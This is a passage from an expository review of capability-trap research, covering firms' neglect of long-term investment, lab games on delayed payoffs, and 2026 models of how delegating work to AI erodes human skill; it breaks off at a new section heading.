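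If all the managers understand this, each will try to spend a little less than the others. Rahmandad compares the situation to a game in which everyone picks a number from a range and the winner is whoever comes closest to a third of the average. Players who think far enough ahead all choose the lowest number allowed. By the same reasoning, every firm would end up spending nothing on development, even though no manager had misunderstood anything. Rahmandad argues this by analogy and did not prove that his market has the same outcome.

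The result also depends on how Rahmandad modeled the market and firms' finances. When total output exceeds demand, customers are divided among the firms in proportion to how much each could produce, so a firm cannot win them with a better product unless it also produces more. Firms cannot borrow or raise money from investors, and a fall in sales immediately cuts their next investment. Changing any of these assumptions would probably make patience more attractive. Rahmandad says his results matter most where budgets follow performance closely and competitors act quickly. He also suggests that the best time to build development skill is while a market is young and growing, when a firm can invest without losing ground.

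### Managers who look for the right workload

Rahmandad's rational firms neglect development because investing in it would put them at a disadvantage in the market. He and Repenning found that managers can also neglect it by mistake, even if nobody sets them an impossible target. *Capability erosion dynamics*, their study of two software organizations, calls this the "adaptation trap". Managers raise the workload a little, see whether results improve, and raise it again if they do. This is a sensible way to look for the best workload, but it leads managers to overshoot it.

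In *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, an earlier study of software teams at a large firm, Rahmandad traced the overload to products already in customers' hands, which need extra work that managers see only after a delay. Customers report faults, and the engineers who wrote the software have to fix them.

As an invented example, suppose that ten engineers need two engineer-years to write each product, and that each product then takes up half an engineer's time in repairs for the next four years. Each product takes four engineer-years in total, so the team can sustain two and a half products a year. In the first year, the team can finish five because it has no old products to repair. If the managers keep promising five a year, by the fifth year repairing the twenty earlier products will take all ten engineers.

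Before promising another product, someone in this position needs an estimate of the repair work each new product will bring, rather than more patience or a better character. That makes the adaptation trap easier to fix than the race between Rahmandad's competing firms, where a manager who knew the full consequences of neglect might still have to accept them.

### Why short-termism seldom ends in disaster

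Rahmandad and colleagues collected mixed evidence on whether cutting long-term spending to meet earnings targets harms firms. In a survey by Graham and colleagues (2005), 78 percent of executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. Gunny (2010) found that firms that cut research or overheads to raise income later earned higher returns on assets. Bhojraj and colleagues (2009) found a better-before-worse pattern, in which firms that narrowly beat forecasts through manipulation gained in share price at first but earned lower returns later.

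Warnings about whole economies have a poor record too. Harold Williams, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in 1980 that a loss of concern for the future was the most fundamental problem facing the country. The United States later had its longest peacetime expansion. Managers in Germany and Japan face less pressure from investors than managers in the United States and Britain, but Rahmandad and colleagues found no systematic evidence that German and Japanese firms perform better.

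In one simulation model, chasing a revenue target does lasting harm only if capability falls below a tipping point. Whether it does depends partly on luck. Two simulated firms each faced two histories of demand with the same average and variability. One firm responded aggressively to every shortfall, while the other protected its capability. In the first history, the firms earned almost the same total revenue, and the aggressive firm's revenue was steadier. In the second, the bad months came in long runs, and the aggressive firm looked better for more than a year before it collapsed.

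They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of policy and variability. The majority of aggressive firms failed when the random swings in demand had a standard deviation above about 10 percent and managers tried to make up most of any shortfall. Few failed in calm markets. Slumps were more dangerous the longer they were relative to how long capability lasts. A firm whose capability lasts ten years can withstand a two-year slump as well as a firm whose capability lasts five years can withstand a one-year slump.

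Extra investment in capability then works like insurance. In the model, a firm that invests 15 percent more than the ideal amount earns somewhat less in normal times but can survive a larger shock. A firm that routinely invests far too little declines even without a shock. The insurance is worth more to a machine tool maker, whose orders may dry up for two years, than to a water company with steady demand.

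Managers in this model, as in the adaptation trap, do not know where the tipping point is. They also keep to the same rule even as capability collapses. Rahmandad and colleagues admit that many real managers would eventually notice the collapse, so the model probably overstates how many firms fail outright.

### When skipping investment is a mistake

Repenning and Sterman mostly explain the neglect of capability development as an error, but in Rahmandad's model, competing firms neglect it even when they see the benefits clearly. To find out which explanation matters more, researchers could compare organizations that face strong competition with those that don't. For example, Rahmandad proposed testing whether firms invest less in long-term capability in markets where early growth pays for further growth.

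MIT's experience is evidence that competition is not the whole explanation. Its maintenance backlog grew for most of a century, even though it could borrow cheaply and was not about to lose its students to a rival with buildings in worse repair. Its administrators may still have had good reasons for letting the backlog grow. If they valued a new laboratory more than a 9 percent annual return, the extra energy program would hardly have been worth the money. But a university that can borrow at 5 percent can often pay for both, so the long neglect of cheap repairs like those in the biology building is hard to defend.

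The departments that Repenning and Sterman studied had fixed staffs and usually could not hire. They were more like Rahmandad's fixed-budget firm, whose best share for development was 24 percent, than his self-financing firm, whose best share was 9 percent, so skipping improvement was probably a mistake for most of them. But a young company that has to meet next month's payroll from this month's sales may be right to skip training that takes two years to pay back, particularly if competitors would take its customers in the meantime.

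Investing too little can be worse than investing nothing, even where a larger investment would pay off. In MIT's simulation, a surge in maintenance cost more than it saved, and in Rahmandad's, a firm lost money by giving 5 percent of its budget to development. A manager who can get only a small, temporary budget would do better to spend it on repairs that pay for themselves within months.

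## Laboratory experiments on choices that pay off late

Nobody knows exactly what MIT should have spent on maintenance, so it is hard to judge how much of its neglect was a mistake. In a laboratory game, researchers write the rules and can work out the best strategy in advance. They can also leave out the rivals and tight budgets that may make it sensible for a firm to neglect the future. Without those pressures, a player who takes the quick gain is more likely to be making a mistake than a real manager who does the same.

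### A service firm with slow returns

Rahmandad and Gary (2023), in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, put players in charge of a simulated service firm. Service firms such as airlines and shops can make money in two ways. On the "low road" they pay little, keep tasks simple and hire fast and cheaply. On the "high road" they pay more, train people and give them a say in how the work is done. Rahmandad and Ton, in *If higher pay is profitable, why is it so rare?*, built a model of such firms from a few real cases and found two peaks in profit, one with low pay and simple tasks and the other with high pay and richer tasks. A firm on the low road therefore can't reach the high road by making small changes and keeping those that raise profit.

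*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, an early version of Rahmandad and Gary's study, describes the design. The researchers made the high road 50 percent more profitable than the low road, but a firm that moved toward it had to pay for better staff and skills well before it benefited. They recruited 859 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A third passed a strict test of attention and understanding, and 249 completed the game attentively.

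Each player ran the firm for four practice rounds of 24 simulated quarters, setting pay and the structure of the work each quarter and watching the profits. The researchers randomly assigned players to short or long delays between decisions and results, and to profits with or without random noise. After practice, players chose a final strategy, and the researchers rewarded them for finding the one with the best long-term performance. Bad quarters during practice did not reduce this reward, so players had good reason to try the high road and wait for the results.

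*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports that long delays moved players' final choices toward low pay and simple tasks. The effects on the performance of those choices, in the units of the simulation, were as follows:

| Condition | Performance compared with short delays and no noise |
|---|---|
| Short delays, noise | −1,603 |
| Long delays, no noise | −3,448 |
| Long delays, noise | −3,678 |

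Noise substantially hurt performance only when delays were short. With long delays, most players ended up with the inefficient strategy even without noise. Delay, noise and the players' backgrounds together explained only 7 percent of the variation in performance, so most of it came from factors the researchers had not measured.

The players in the published paper's two experiments included experienced managers and members of the general public. Longer delays pushed both groups toward strategies with rapid returns, so the bias isn't confined to people without management experience.

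Rahmandad and Gary also found that delay and uncertainty made players stick to the strategy they initially believed in. This hurt the managers more than the general public. The managers were surer of their initial beliefs, and they did worse when the simulated firm worked differently from what they expected. Slow and noisy results are weak evidence of whether a strategy is working, so the outcome depends more on a player's starting beliefs, and a confident player needs more contrary evidence before changing course. The same confidence would presumably help a manager whose beliefs happened to be right.

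If managers in an industry share the same beliefs, they will tend to settle on the same strategy. Rahmandad and Gary suggest that delays may reduce the differences between firms in this way. A manager who compared her firm with its competitors would then see little sign that a better strategy existed.

### The Harvard game

A service firm has many variables, and players may simply have lost track of them. Psychologists have long used a much simpler task, the Harvard game, in which a player repeatedly chooses between two buttons. One button always pays more at that moment, but each press of it lowers the later payoffs from both.

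An invented version shows how this works. Let n be the number of times a player has pressed green in the last ten presses.

payoff from blue = 10 − n

payoff from green = 13 − n

Pressing green always earns 3 points more than pressing blue, but it also takes 1 point off each of the next ten presses. A player who always presses green earns 3 points per press, while one who always presses blue earns 10. Pressing green is worthwhile only when almost no presses remain.

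Suppose someone has been pressing green and switches to blue. The next seven payoffs are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, where green would have kept paying 3. The player is worse off for three presses and makes up the loss only after seven, which is a small worse-before-better path. Switching from blue to green has the opposite effect. The first payoffs are 13, 12 and 11, so the switch seems like a good decision until payoffs fall below the 10 that blue would have kept paying.

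Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec (2021), in *What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?*, ran experiments of this kind online. In the game, which Denrell described in Warwick Business School's *Why do managers make bad strategic decisions*, players pressed a green or a blue button 500 times, and their last ten choices set the payoffs. The researchers varied how much they told the players. Even players who knew how the payoffs worked made the best choice only 68 percent of the time. In the invented version above, a player who chose the better button 68 percent of the time, spread evenly through the game, would earn about 7.8 points a press instead of 10. The 68 percent is an average, so it may combine players who solved the game with others who never did.

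The researchers also gave some participants full information and asked them to analyze the problem and propose a solution without pressing any buttons. These participants' solutions did worse in the long run. Yet people in the same research who systematically thought through the trade-off between immediate and later payoffs clearly outperformed the rest. Careful thought evidently helps people who know how to apply it to this sort of problem, but asking people to think doesn't teach them how. Most players tried things out, compared recent payoffs and settled for a rule that was good enough.

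In one experiment, most players did break the habit. In *Strategies using recent feedback lead to matching or maximising behaviours*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2018) gave 141 Chinese undergraduates 100 presses each in a variant of the game where the tempting button paid more only until a student had used it for about three quarters of the last 20 presses. Under the researchers' formula, a student who kept to that mix would earn about 51 points a press, while one who always pressed the other button would eventually earn 168.

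The students played in three groups of 47. The first group saw only the latest payoff. The second also saw a record of up to 20 recent choices and payoffs in chronological order. In both groups, nearly 60 percent of students followed the short-sighted strategy, and most scored around 5,000. The third group saw the record split in two, with each button's payoffs beside that button. These students could see at a glance that one button's payoffs fell as they used it and the other's rose. Only about 25 percent of them followed the short-sighted strategy, while 55 percent adopted the best strategy, which brought scores of about 12,000.

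A plant could fairly easily create something closer to the split display by charting pumps on planned maintenance separately from pumps without it. A single chart of weekly output mixes the effects of everything its managers have done, much like the single record of presses. The analogy is limited because the students saw the trend within a couple of minutes, while a plant might wait a year for it.

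### Investing in one's own skill

The loss in the Harvard game comes from an arbitrary rule. Gunawardena, Friesen and Kalaycı (2025), in *No Pain, No Gain*, built a game around something more familiar, the way practice makes later practice easier. A person who is already fit finds a run less painful than a beginner does. In each of ten periods, players chose how much to invest, up to 100 points:

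return this period = 5 × investment − 8 × investment² / (1 + skill)

skill next period = investment + half of current skill

Players began with a skill of 100. In the first period, investing 32 points brings the highest immediate return, about 79, while investing 64 brings a loss of about 4. Yet the plan that earns the most over all ten periods starts at roughly 64 and raises investment until the fourth period. This plan earns less in each of the first three periods than a short-sighted plan that always picks the best immediate return, and its total earnings don't move ahead until the seventh. By the end it has earned 614 points, against 386 for the short-sighted plan.

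The 201 participants received all the equations, with graphs and explanations, and had to answer questions about them correctly before starting. Nothing in the game was random. The session took about an hour, so nobody had to wait long for a reward. Each participant played the ten periods five times.

Players earned an average of 320 points in the first game and 424 in the fifth. In the group that received no information about other players, no one reached 614 points in any of the five games. Players learned mostly in the first three games, after which their earnings leveled off a little above what short-sighted play would earn.

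The pattern of investment hardly improved. In the first game, 49 percent of the players whose investment trend the researchers could classify reduced their investment at every step from the first period to the fourth, although the best plan was to increase it. Around 60 percent did so in later games. No more than 5 percent increased it at every step. Players who followed the declining pattern in one game had an 85 percent chance of following it in the next.

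Gunawardena and colleagues showed some participants the investments of the best player from a pilot session, which rose over the first five periods. Some also saw that player's earnings or how confident the player had been. Participants who saw only the investments earned about 30 points more than those who saw nothing, a weak result that could be due to chance. Adding the earnings or the confidence did not help. Many participants copied the high opening investment but then let it decline as before, instead of raising it as the best player had.

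Many players also thought they were doing much better than they were. In 41 to 55 percent of games, depending on the group, they overestimated their share of the maximum possible earnings by more than 10 percentage points. Players who overestimated in one game earned somewhat less in the next, though the difference was small once the researchers accounted for practice. Players knew exactly what they had earned but not the maximum possible, much like a firm that has skipped improvement for years.

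The screen may have caused part of the underinvestment. As players moved a slider to choose an investment, the screen showed them the return for that period but not the effect on later periods. Gunawardena and colleagues did this deliberately, to imitate real life, where the effort of practicing is easier to feel than its eventual value. But the Chinese students' results suggest that a different display could have led to different choices.

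In an experiment by Gill on investment in a team's shared skill, people also invested less than would have been efficient, but they responded strongly to changes in incentives. Because players depended on their teammates, some may have invested less because they doubted the others would invest, rather than because they overlooked the later gain.

### Whether markets correct the error

Economists would expect markets to limit such mistakes, since a player who understands the value of long-term investment can profit from those who don't. *Do Markets Mitigate Misperceptions of Feedback?* tested several ways of setting prices in games where decisions had delayed effects. Markets improved performance but left it well below the best possible.

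Trading made things worse in experiments that pitted short-term against long-term payoffs. *Can learning and markets solve challenges to dynamic decision making?* reports that markets aggravated people's failures and could even lead them to learn the wrong lesson. *Do experience and markets eliminate strategic opportunities* adds that trading widened the gap between players, because sophisticated ones exploited those who undervalued long-term resources. The findings are compatible because the games and markets differed. Neither gives much support to the idea that competition would quickly remove managers who neglect capability, since sophisticated traders can profit without the others necessarily learning from it.

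### Misunderstanding or sensible learning

Researchers disagree about why people do badly in these games. Some think people don't grasp how today's choice changes tomorrow's options, or can't work out what to do about it. Others think people learn in a reasonable way from misleading feedback. For example, someone who tries a strategy that pays off late, sees profits fall for three quarters in a row and gives up has responded to the evidence, but that evidence came too early to show the strategy's benefits.

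*Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* (Rahmandad, 2008) makes a good case for the second account, using simulated organizations that kept updating their beliefs about which actions worked but still often settled into inferior routines. One reason was that they abandoned long-term strategies too soon, because the early steps look worthless until an organization has completed the whole strategy at least once. Longer delays also increase the number of possible histories a learner has to tell apart. If the payoff depends on the last two choices between two buttons, there are four histories, but if it depends on the last ten, there are 1,024.

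The experiments with Rahmandad and Gary's service firm cannot show whether players misunderstood the firm or learned sensibly from limited evidence. A player who misunderstood the firm would take the low road more often when delays were long, but so would a sensible learner with only 24 quarters in each round. The managers' attachment to their old beliefs is just as ambiguous, because giving weight to experience is reasonable when new evidence is poor and is a mistake only if the weight is too great.

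Games with complete information distinguish better between the accounts, because players don't have to learn the rules. People still did badly in the 500-press game and in the game about skill. *Can learning and markets solve challenges to dynamic decision making?* describes experiments that removed other obstacles to learning, including ambiguity, having many situations to keep track of, and the need to explore or remember. None of these explained the failures. As the task became simpler, people fell further behind learning algorithms, which is evidence against the idea that they were learning about as well as anyone could.

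The results with the split display support the same conclusion. The students gained a great deal from it, even though it contained the same kind of record as the single list and so would have barely helped an ideal learner.

So misunderstanding is enough to produce short-sighted choices, even with perfect feedback. Feedback still matters, because longer delays in the service firm led to worse strategies even though the high road's advantage was the same. Real managers have neither the equations nor a list of payoffs, so they probably face both misunderstanding and poor feedback. Warwick Business School reports some evidence that business simulations make managers more alert to such trade-offs, which was also the hope behind Du Pont's Manufacturing Game. But people often fail to apply what they learned in one problem to another.

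Another possible explanation for some of the results is that the players didn't care enough. In the game about skill, the best plan was worth £2.28 more than the short-sighted one, but the researchers paid for only one of the five games, chosen at random, so switching to the best plan in that game raised a player's expected pay by 46 pence. The Chinese students stood to gain about 7 yuan, roughly a dollar. A player might reasonably settle for a decent result when so little money was at stake. Low stakes can't easily explain why a rearranged display helped so much, but they may account for a good part of the gap in the harder game, where finding the best plan means working backward from the last period.

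### From the game to the firm

Managers might do better than a lone player in these experiments, because they have far more at stake than a few pounds and have colleagues, accountants and years of records to help them. They might also do worse, because their bosses judge them every quarter and they may change jobs before an investment pays off. The experiments don't show which effect is larger. They also don't show that patience usually pays in business, because the researchers built the high road's 50 percent advantage into the simulation. A real firm may have good reasons for taking the low road.

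The games also test only part of the capability trap. They show people choosing a quick gain over a larger late one, but nobody in them has to meet an output target that grows harder to reach as capability falls, and there are no workers for a frustrated manager to blame. In the game about skill, players started each attempt with the same skill. *The effect of capability building and capability erosion delays on learning* describes an online experiment that comes closer, a simulation of humanitarian relief based on a capability-trap model. The experiment is designed to test separately how the time it takes to build capability and the time it takes to lose it affect what players learn, but the paper gives no results.

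## Mathematical models of handing work to AI and losing skill

In the laboratory, players who neglected their skill earned less later because they had nothing to replace it. Someone who delegates work to AI has a substitute, so her results may hold up while her own skill fades. Three mathematical models from 2026 describe when this loss of skill would hurt her, her employer or neither. The models use different symbols, but this section uses S for a person's unaided skill and D for the share of the work that she delegates.

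### Why a well-informed person might accept a loss

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, modeled one worker and a decision-maker who chooses how much of her work to delegate. Without AI, her output equals her skill. With AI it is:

output = (1 − D) × S + D × (a + b × S − g × D)

The first term is the work she does herself. In the second, a is the benefit that anyone would get from the tool, and b measures how much more a skilled person gets out of it. The g term makes each further task less rewarding to delegate, because people hand over the easiest ones first. The same AI can have different values of a and b in different workflows. Drafting reports from a template has a high a and a low b, while advising a client on strategy has the reverse, since a veteran consultant knows what to ask.

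yearly change in S = k × [M × (1 − D) − S]

M is the skill an analyst would reach by doing all her work herself, and k sets the speed of both learning and forgetting. If she delegates a constant share D of her work, her skill settles at M × (1 − D), so an analyst who delegates half her work ends up with half of M.

The decision-maker knows all this and may still choose a path that ends in lower output, because the gain from AI comes at once while the loss of skill comes later and so counts for less. With b = 1, M = 1, k = 0.3 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, the decision-maker is better off using AI if a exceeds 0.75, but long-run output is higher than without AI only if a exceeds 1.25. Between these two thresholds, the early surplus outweighs the permanent shortfall for the decision-maker. At a discount rate of 33 percent, the range widens to 0.48–1.52.

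### A worker and her manager

In a numerical case from the paper, a = 0.8, b = 1.3, k = 0.3 and M = 1. The worker plans for a ten-year career and has a discount rate of 10 percent, while her manager expects to stay about three years and has one of 33 percent. Caosun and Aral report the long-run delegation and skill that each would choose. Setting g = 1 reproduces their results, and the equations then give the output as well:

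| | Worker decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Share delegated at first | 16% | 29% |
| Share delegated in the long run | 14% | 26% |
| Long-run skill | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Output just after adoption | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| Long-run output | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Time until output falls below 1 | 7.8 years | 4.7 years |

On the first day under the manager, the worker still has a skill of 1. She does 70.8 percent of the work herself and delegates 29.2 percent, so output is 0.708 + 0.292 × (0.8 + 1.3 − 0.292), or about 1.24. After three years, output is still 5 percent above its old level, so it falls below that level under a successor.

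The worker would also accept a long-run loss, though a smaller one. Discounted at her own rate, her total future output is worth 10.25 if she decides how much work to delegate to AI, 10.07 if the manager decides, and 10 without AI. In this case the manager overuses AI, but the worker is still slightly better off than without it. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which she is worse off, which small changes to this example would produce. A manager who expected to stay a little under two and a half years would delegate enough to bring the worker's total below 10. The original manager's choice would also leave her worse off if skill were worth about 4 percent more to her than her output shows, perhaps because it helps her find another job.

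Going back would also be slow and would follow a worse-before-better path. If the successor stopped using AI entirely once output had settled at 0.94, output would drop immediately to 0.74. The worker would need almost five years of practice to get back to 0.94 and about 14 years to make up the lost output.

### Five outcomes

Caosun and Aral sort uses of AI into five regions by how much the decision-maker delegates and what happens to output in the long run.

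| Region | Best choice for the decision-maker | Long-run output compared with no AI | Their examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | No AI | Same | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| II | Delegate some work | Lower | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts |
| III | Delegate everything | Lower | Customer service scripts |
| IV | Delegate some work | Higher | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
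| V | Delegate everything | Higher | Data entry, routine letters |

The case of the worker and her manager is in region II. In regions III and V, the worker's skill falls to zero, and the outcome depends only on whether the AI alone produces more than she could at her best. The examples illustrate the regions and are not measurements. Redesigning the workflow could move a job from one region to another.

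If b is below 1, the tool helps weaker workers most, so they delegate most and lose skill fastest. Caosun and Aral conclude that a team can then split permanently, with some members reaching their full potential and others losing all their skill. In their example, potential skill is 5, and everyone who starts below about 1.67 loses everything. The example is less convincing than the general idea, because the equations give that threshold for a decision-maker who ignores the future completely. At the example's stated discount rate of 10 percent, a worker with no skill would produce a total worth 25 by practicing without AI and only 15 by delegating everything, so a far-sighted decision-maker would let her practice. A permanent split is more plausible under very impatient managers.

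The numbers in the model are illustrative. Caosun and Aral had no direct measure of a, and they used a database's ratings of how much each occupation depends on judgment as a proxy for b. These ratings separated three experiments in which AI mainly helped weaker workers from two in which it mainly helped stronger ones. This partly supports dividing the benefit in two, but it doesn't test the loss of skill.

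The long-run loss depends more on the assumption that skill shrinks in proportion to practice. If the worker could delegate a quarter of her work and keep 95 percent of her skill, output at the manager's long-run share of delegation would settle at about 1.16 instead of 0.94. Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI never teaches her anything, and they say their results don't apply where it does. In a more general version of their argument, which doesn't rely on these equations, a little delegation lowers long-run output whenever the immediate gain is smaller than the value of the skill eventually lost.

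### Two stable states and a boundary

Nobody looks ahead in the second model. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, describe a learner who does many similar tasks, compares her own results with the AI's and gives more of the work to whichever does better. The AI's skill, A, is on the same scale from 0 to 1 as hers:

change in S = S × (1 − S) × [(1 − D) × (1 − S) − f × D × S]

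change in D = r × D × (1 − D) × [(1 − S)² − (1 − A)²]

The first equation combines learning from the tasks she does herself with forgetting from the ones she delegates, and f is the strength of forgetting. In the second equation, the two squared terms are the average losses from her errors and from the AI's, and r is how quickly she changes her habits.

If she always delegates the same share, her skill settles at the same level wherever it started. With f = 2, someone who always delegates 20 percent ends up with a skill of 0.67. When delegation responds to results, there are two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation. The workshop example likewise had no tipping point as long as its managers kept to a fixed division of time.

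The boundary between the two outcomes is a curve, because it depends on both skill and habit. One point on it is easy to calculate. For a learner exactly as skilled as the AI, the critical share is:

D = (1 − A) / (1 − A + f × A)

With A = 0.5 and f = 2, the critical share is one third for a learner who starts with a skill of 0.5. If she starts by delegating 30 percent of her work, she will end up doing all of it herself, and if she starts by delegating 40 percent, she will end up doing none. The critical share is lower for less skilled learners, and better AI lowers it for everyone. If A rises to 0.8, the critical share is 11 percent for a learner with a skill of 0.8 and no higher for anyone less skilled, so a learner with a skill of 0.5 who delegates 30 percent is now above it.

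Huang and Vishnoi chose these values for illustration, and their worked example of fitting the model uses invented data. The two outcomes persisted when they measured errors in other ways, added a second skill or let learners misjudge how good the AI is, although for several of these variants they showed this only by simulation, not proof. When learners overestimated the AI, more of them ended up with the worse of the two outcomes.

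The extreme end points are less robust. In one variant, the learner also learns from studying the AI's answers. If this learning is as strong as the forgetting, the low state rises from no skill to half the AI's level. A student who reads worked solutions carefully may be closer to this variant than to the main model.

### Skill and delegation in a population

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, added social pressure. In their model people delegate more when the AI is more capable than they are, and also when those around them delegate:

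change in S = l × (S + 0.01) × (1 − S) × (1 − D) − f × S × D

change in D = r × (A − S) × D × (1 − D) + s × D × (1 − D) × average D

The parameters l, f and r set the speeds of learning, forgetting and adoption, and s sets the strength of social pressure. The factor S + 0.01 reflects the idea that people need some skill to gain more. The 0.01 leaves a small chance of relearning from nothing.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps, starting with a skill of about 0.8 and 10 percent delegation. When A was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.59 with A at 0.85, at 0.16 with A at 0.90 and at 0.045 with A at 0.95. They put the threshold at about 0.85. They took the name "enrichment paradox" from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilize the balance between prey and predators.

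When Park and colleagues varied the speeds, the threshold moved only between about 0.82 and 0.92. But it also depends on people's initial skill and how much they delegate at the start. In the same equations without random fluctuations, people who begin with a skill of 0.95 and delegate 2 percent keep nearly all their skill for any A below 1. The threshold of 0.85 therefore depends as much on this particular population as on AI. Park and colleagues call the threshold a hypothesis and say that existing evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not a sudden collapse.

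Occasional failures of the AI preserved skill in the simulations, because they forced people to practice. With A at 0.90, skill ended at 0.127 if the AI never failed, 0.278 if it was unavailable in 20 percent of steps, and 0.346 if it was unavailable in 25 percent. But the model leaves out whatever goes wrong during a failure, so it can't show that unreliable AI would be better overall.

Planned practice had a similar effect. When people had to do 20 percent of their tasks unaided, skill ended at 0.305 instead of 0.159, which is the paper's headline gain of 92 percent. The AI failed 5 percent of the time in both cases. The final skill level was still less than a third of full skill. People had started at about 0.8, so they lost more than 60 percent of their skill, which contradicts the introduction's claim that this policy preserves "the majority of human capability." Even 40 percent unaided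 work raised final skill only to 0.528. These results come from a model and don't show how well practice rules work in real organizations.

### Whether lost skill can come back

Park and colleagues describe complete dependence as nearly irreversible and write that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Their equation implies a faster recovery. If the AI disappeared and people with no skill practiced all the time, skill would grow by only 0.0005 in the first step, but growth would speed up as skill returned, and skill would reach 0.5 after about 92 steps. Full delegation takes about as many steps to reduce skill from 0.8 to 0.05.

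The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 steps for this recovery, apparently because it assumes that recovery continues at its slow initial rate, while the main text gives a recovery time of 78. If a step is a month, 92 steps are less than eight years. Making the small chance of relearning from nothing a hundred times smaller only doubles the recovery time. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker who stops using AI regains half her lost skill in 2.3 years.

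In the model, dependence lasts as long as the AI remains available, because people who have lost their skill have no reason to practice. This is a weaker claim than irreversibility, though it may matter more in practice. An organization could rebuild the skill but would have to accept worse work in the meantime.

Park and colleagues calculated four rates of forgetting, each to reproduce one measured decline in students' exam results, colonoscopy, navigation or flying. Because they fitted a separate rate to each observation, the model was bound to match all four. For the pilots, they treated a 38 percent failure rate on a task as a 38 percent loss of skill, which would be right only if nearly all the pilots had passed before and those who failed had lost all their skill. The main simulations use a forgetting rate of 0.03 per step, which differs from all four fitted rates.

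Park and colleagues also fitted the model to mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of school students, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It accounts for 94.6 percent of the variation with three parameters. Almost all the data predate chatbots, so they used internet access as a proxy for delegation. Much of the variation could come from lasting gaps between high-scoring and low-scoring countries, which any model given the starting scores would capture. Schools also changed in many other ways over those two decades, and Park and colleagues accept that the fit doesn't establish a cause.

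### Delegation as a shortcut

In capability trap terms, delegating tasks to AI is the shortcut, and continuing to do some tasks unaided is the investment in skill. The manager in the worked case follows a better-before-worse path, with a grace period of 4.7 years during which output is higher.

In a factory, a missed target closes the feedback loop, whereas in the models of Huang and Vishnoi and of Park and colleagues, the loop closes because a person delegates more as her own work compares increasingly badly with the AI's. This can happen without a demanding boss or a missed target, so even a hobbyist can be affected.

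The loop also does not always reinforce itself. When b is above 1, the tool becomes less useful to the worker as her judgment fades. This happens in the worked case, where delegation falls from 29 to 26 percent. Whether delegation can keep rising as skill fades in this model depends on whether the AI replaces skill or is more useful to skilled workers.

None of the three models includes an output target, but adding one would bring back the original trap. Suppose the manager saw output of 1.24 in the first month and made that the target. The worker could not meet it unaided even with her full skill of 1, so any time she spent practicing would make her miss it. As her skill faded she would fall short anyway, and delegating more would be the quickest way to catch up.

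### When output never falls

Pumps don't get better while a plant neglects them, but AI does get better while people neglect their skills. This is the main difference from the capability trap, and it can reverse the conclusion about output. In the worked case, better AI means a higher a. If the manager still decides, the equations give these long-run results:

| a | Share delegated | Unaided skill | Output with AI |
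|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 26% | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 34% | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| 1.3 | 46% | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 75% | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 3.0 | 100% | 0 | 2.00 |

Improving the AI by a quarter, from a = 0.8 to a = 1.0, adds only about 1 percent to long-run output, because the manager delegates more and the worker loses more skill. When a is above 1.3, output never falls below its starting level. At 3.0, the worker has no skill left and output has doubled. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that better AI could push organizations into region V.

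Improving AI also reverses one of Huang and Vishnoi's results. They prove that a learner who starts less skilled than the AI will eventually do worse by delegating than she would have without the AI. The proof assumes that the AI's skill stays fixed below 1, while a person who keeps practicing approaches perfection. If the learner ends up delegating everything, her eventual loss is (1 − A)², where A is the AI's skill. That is 0.04 for a skill of 0.8 and 0.0001 for a skill of 0.99. In one extension, they let the AI improve toward perfection too. The equations then imply that the learner who delegates loses all her skill but ends up permanently ahead of where she would have been without the AI, because the AI's errors shrink faster than a practicing person's.

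Park and colleagues track skill and delegation but not output. Output can be estimated by assuming that people produce at their own skill level on the work they keep and at the AI's level, A, on the work they delegate. With A at 0.90, the simulated population would start with an output of 0.81. If everyone then delegated everything, output would rise to 0.90 while human skill disappeared.

A was measured by dividing AI scores on four professional and academic tests by those of human experts. OpenAI's GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and its GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025, on a scale capped at 1. In the model, dependence is the only stable outcome once A reaches 1, though people who delegate everything would then also produce as much as experts.

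Lost skill then does not harm output, and it may free time for something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. When people spent the time they saved on the second skill, their total capability rose modestly above the starting level, but when AI could do both tasks, both skills collapsed. That would be a serious loss to someone who values being able to do the work, but it may not matter to a firm that only wants the letters typed.

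The lost skill matters if the firm has to work without the AI. The table's figure for unaided skill is also the worker's output on the day the AI stops. With a at 2.0, output would drop from 1.25 to 0.25. Short failures might still be tolerable on average, since the AI could be down for almost a quarter of the time before average output fell below 1. A translation agency can wait a day for the service to return, but average output is a poor guide when a single failure can be disastrous, as it can for an aircraft in flight. If the AI were withdrawn permanently, output would be low from the first day and the firm would need years to rebuild the skill.

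Checking the AI's work takes skill even if the AI never stops working. Caosun and Aral include this checking in b, which they hold fixed, but they note that people tend to accept a tool's answers more passively as they get used to it. If so, b falls even when the AI doesn't change. Mistakes that an expert would once have caught then get through, and a manager who counts finished tasks sees no difference.

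## Trials and field observations of skill after AI use

The models in the previous section assume that people lose skill when they delegate. Researchers can test this by letting some people work with AI, taking it away, and comparing them with people who never had it. Most such trials have used students or paid volunteers and lasted between a few minutes and a school term. People who do badly once the AI is gone may have lost a skill, never learned it, or stopped trying. The models mostly concern the loss of existing skills, though a firm whose junior staff never learn the work would eventually be just as short of experts.

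### Practicing with a chatbot

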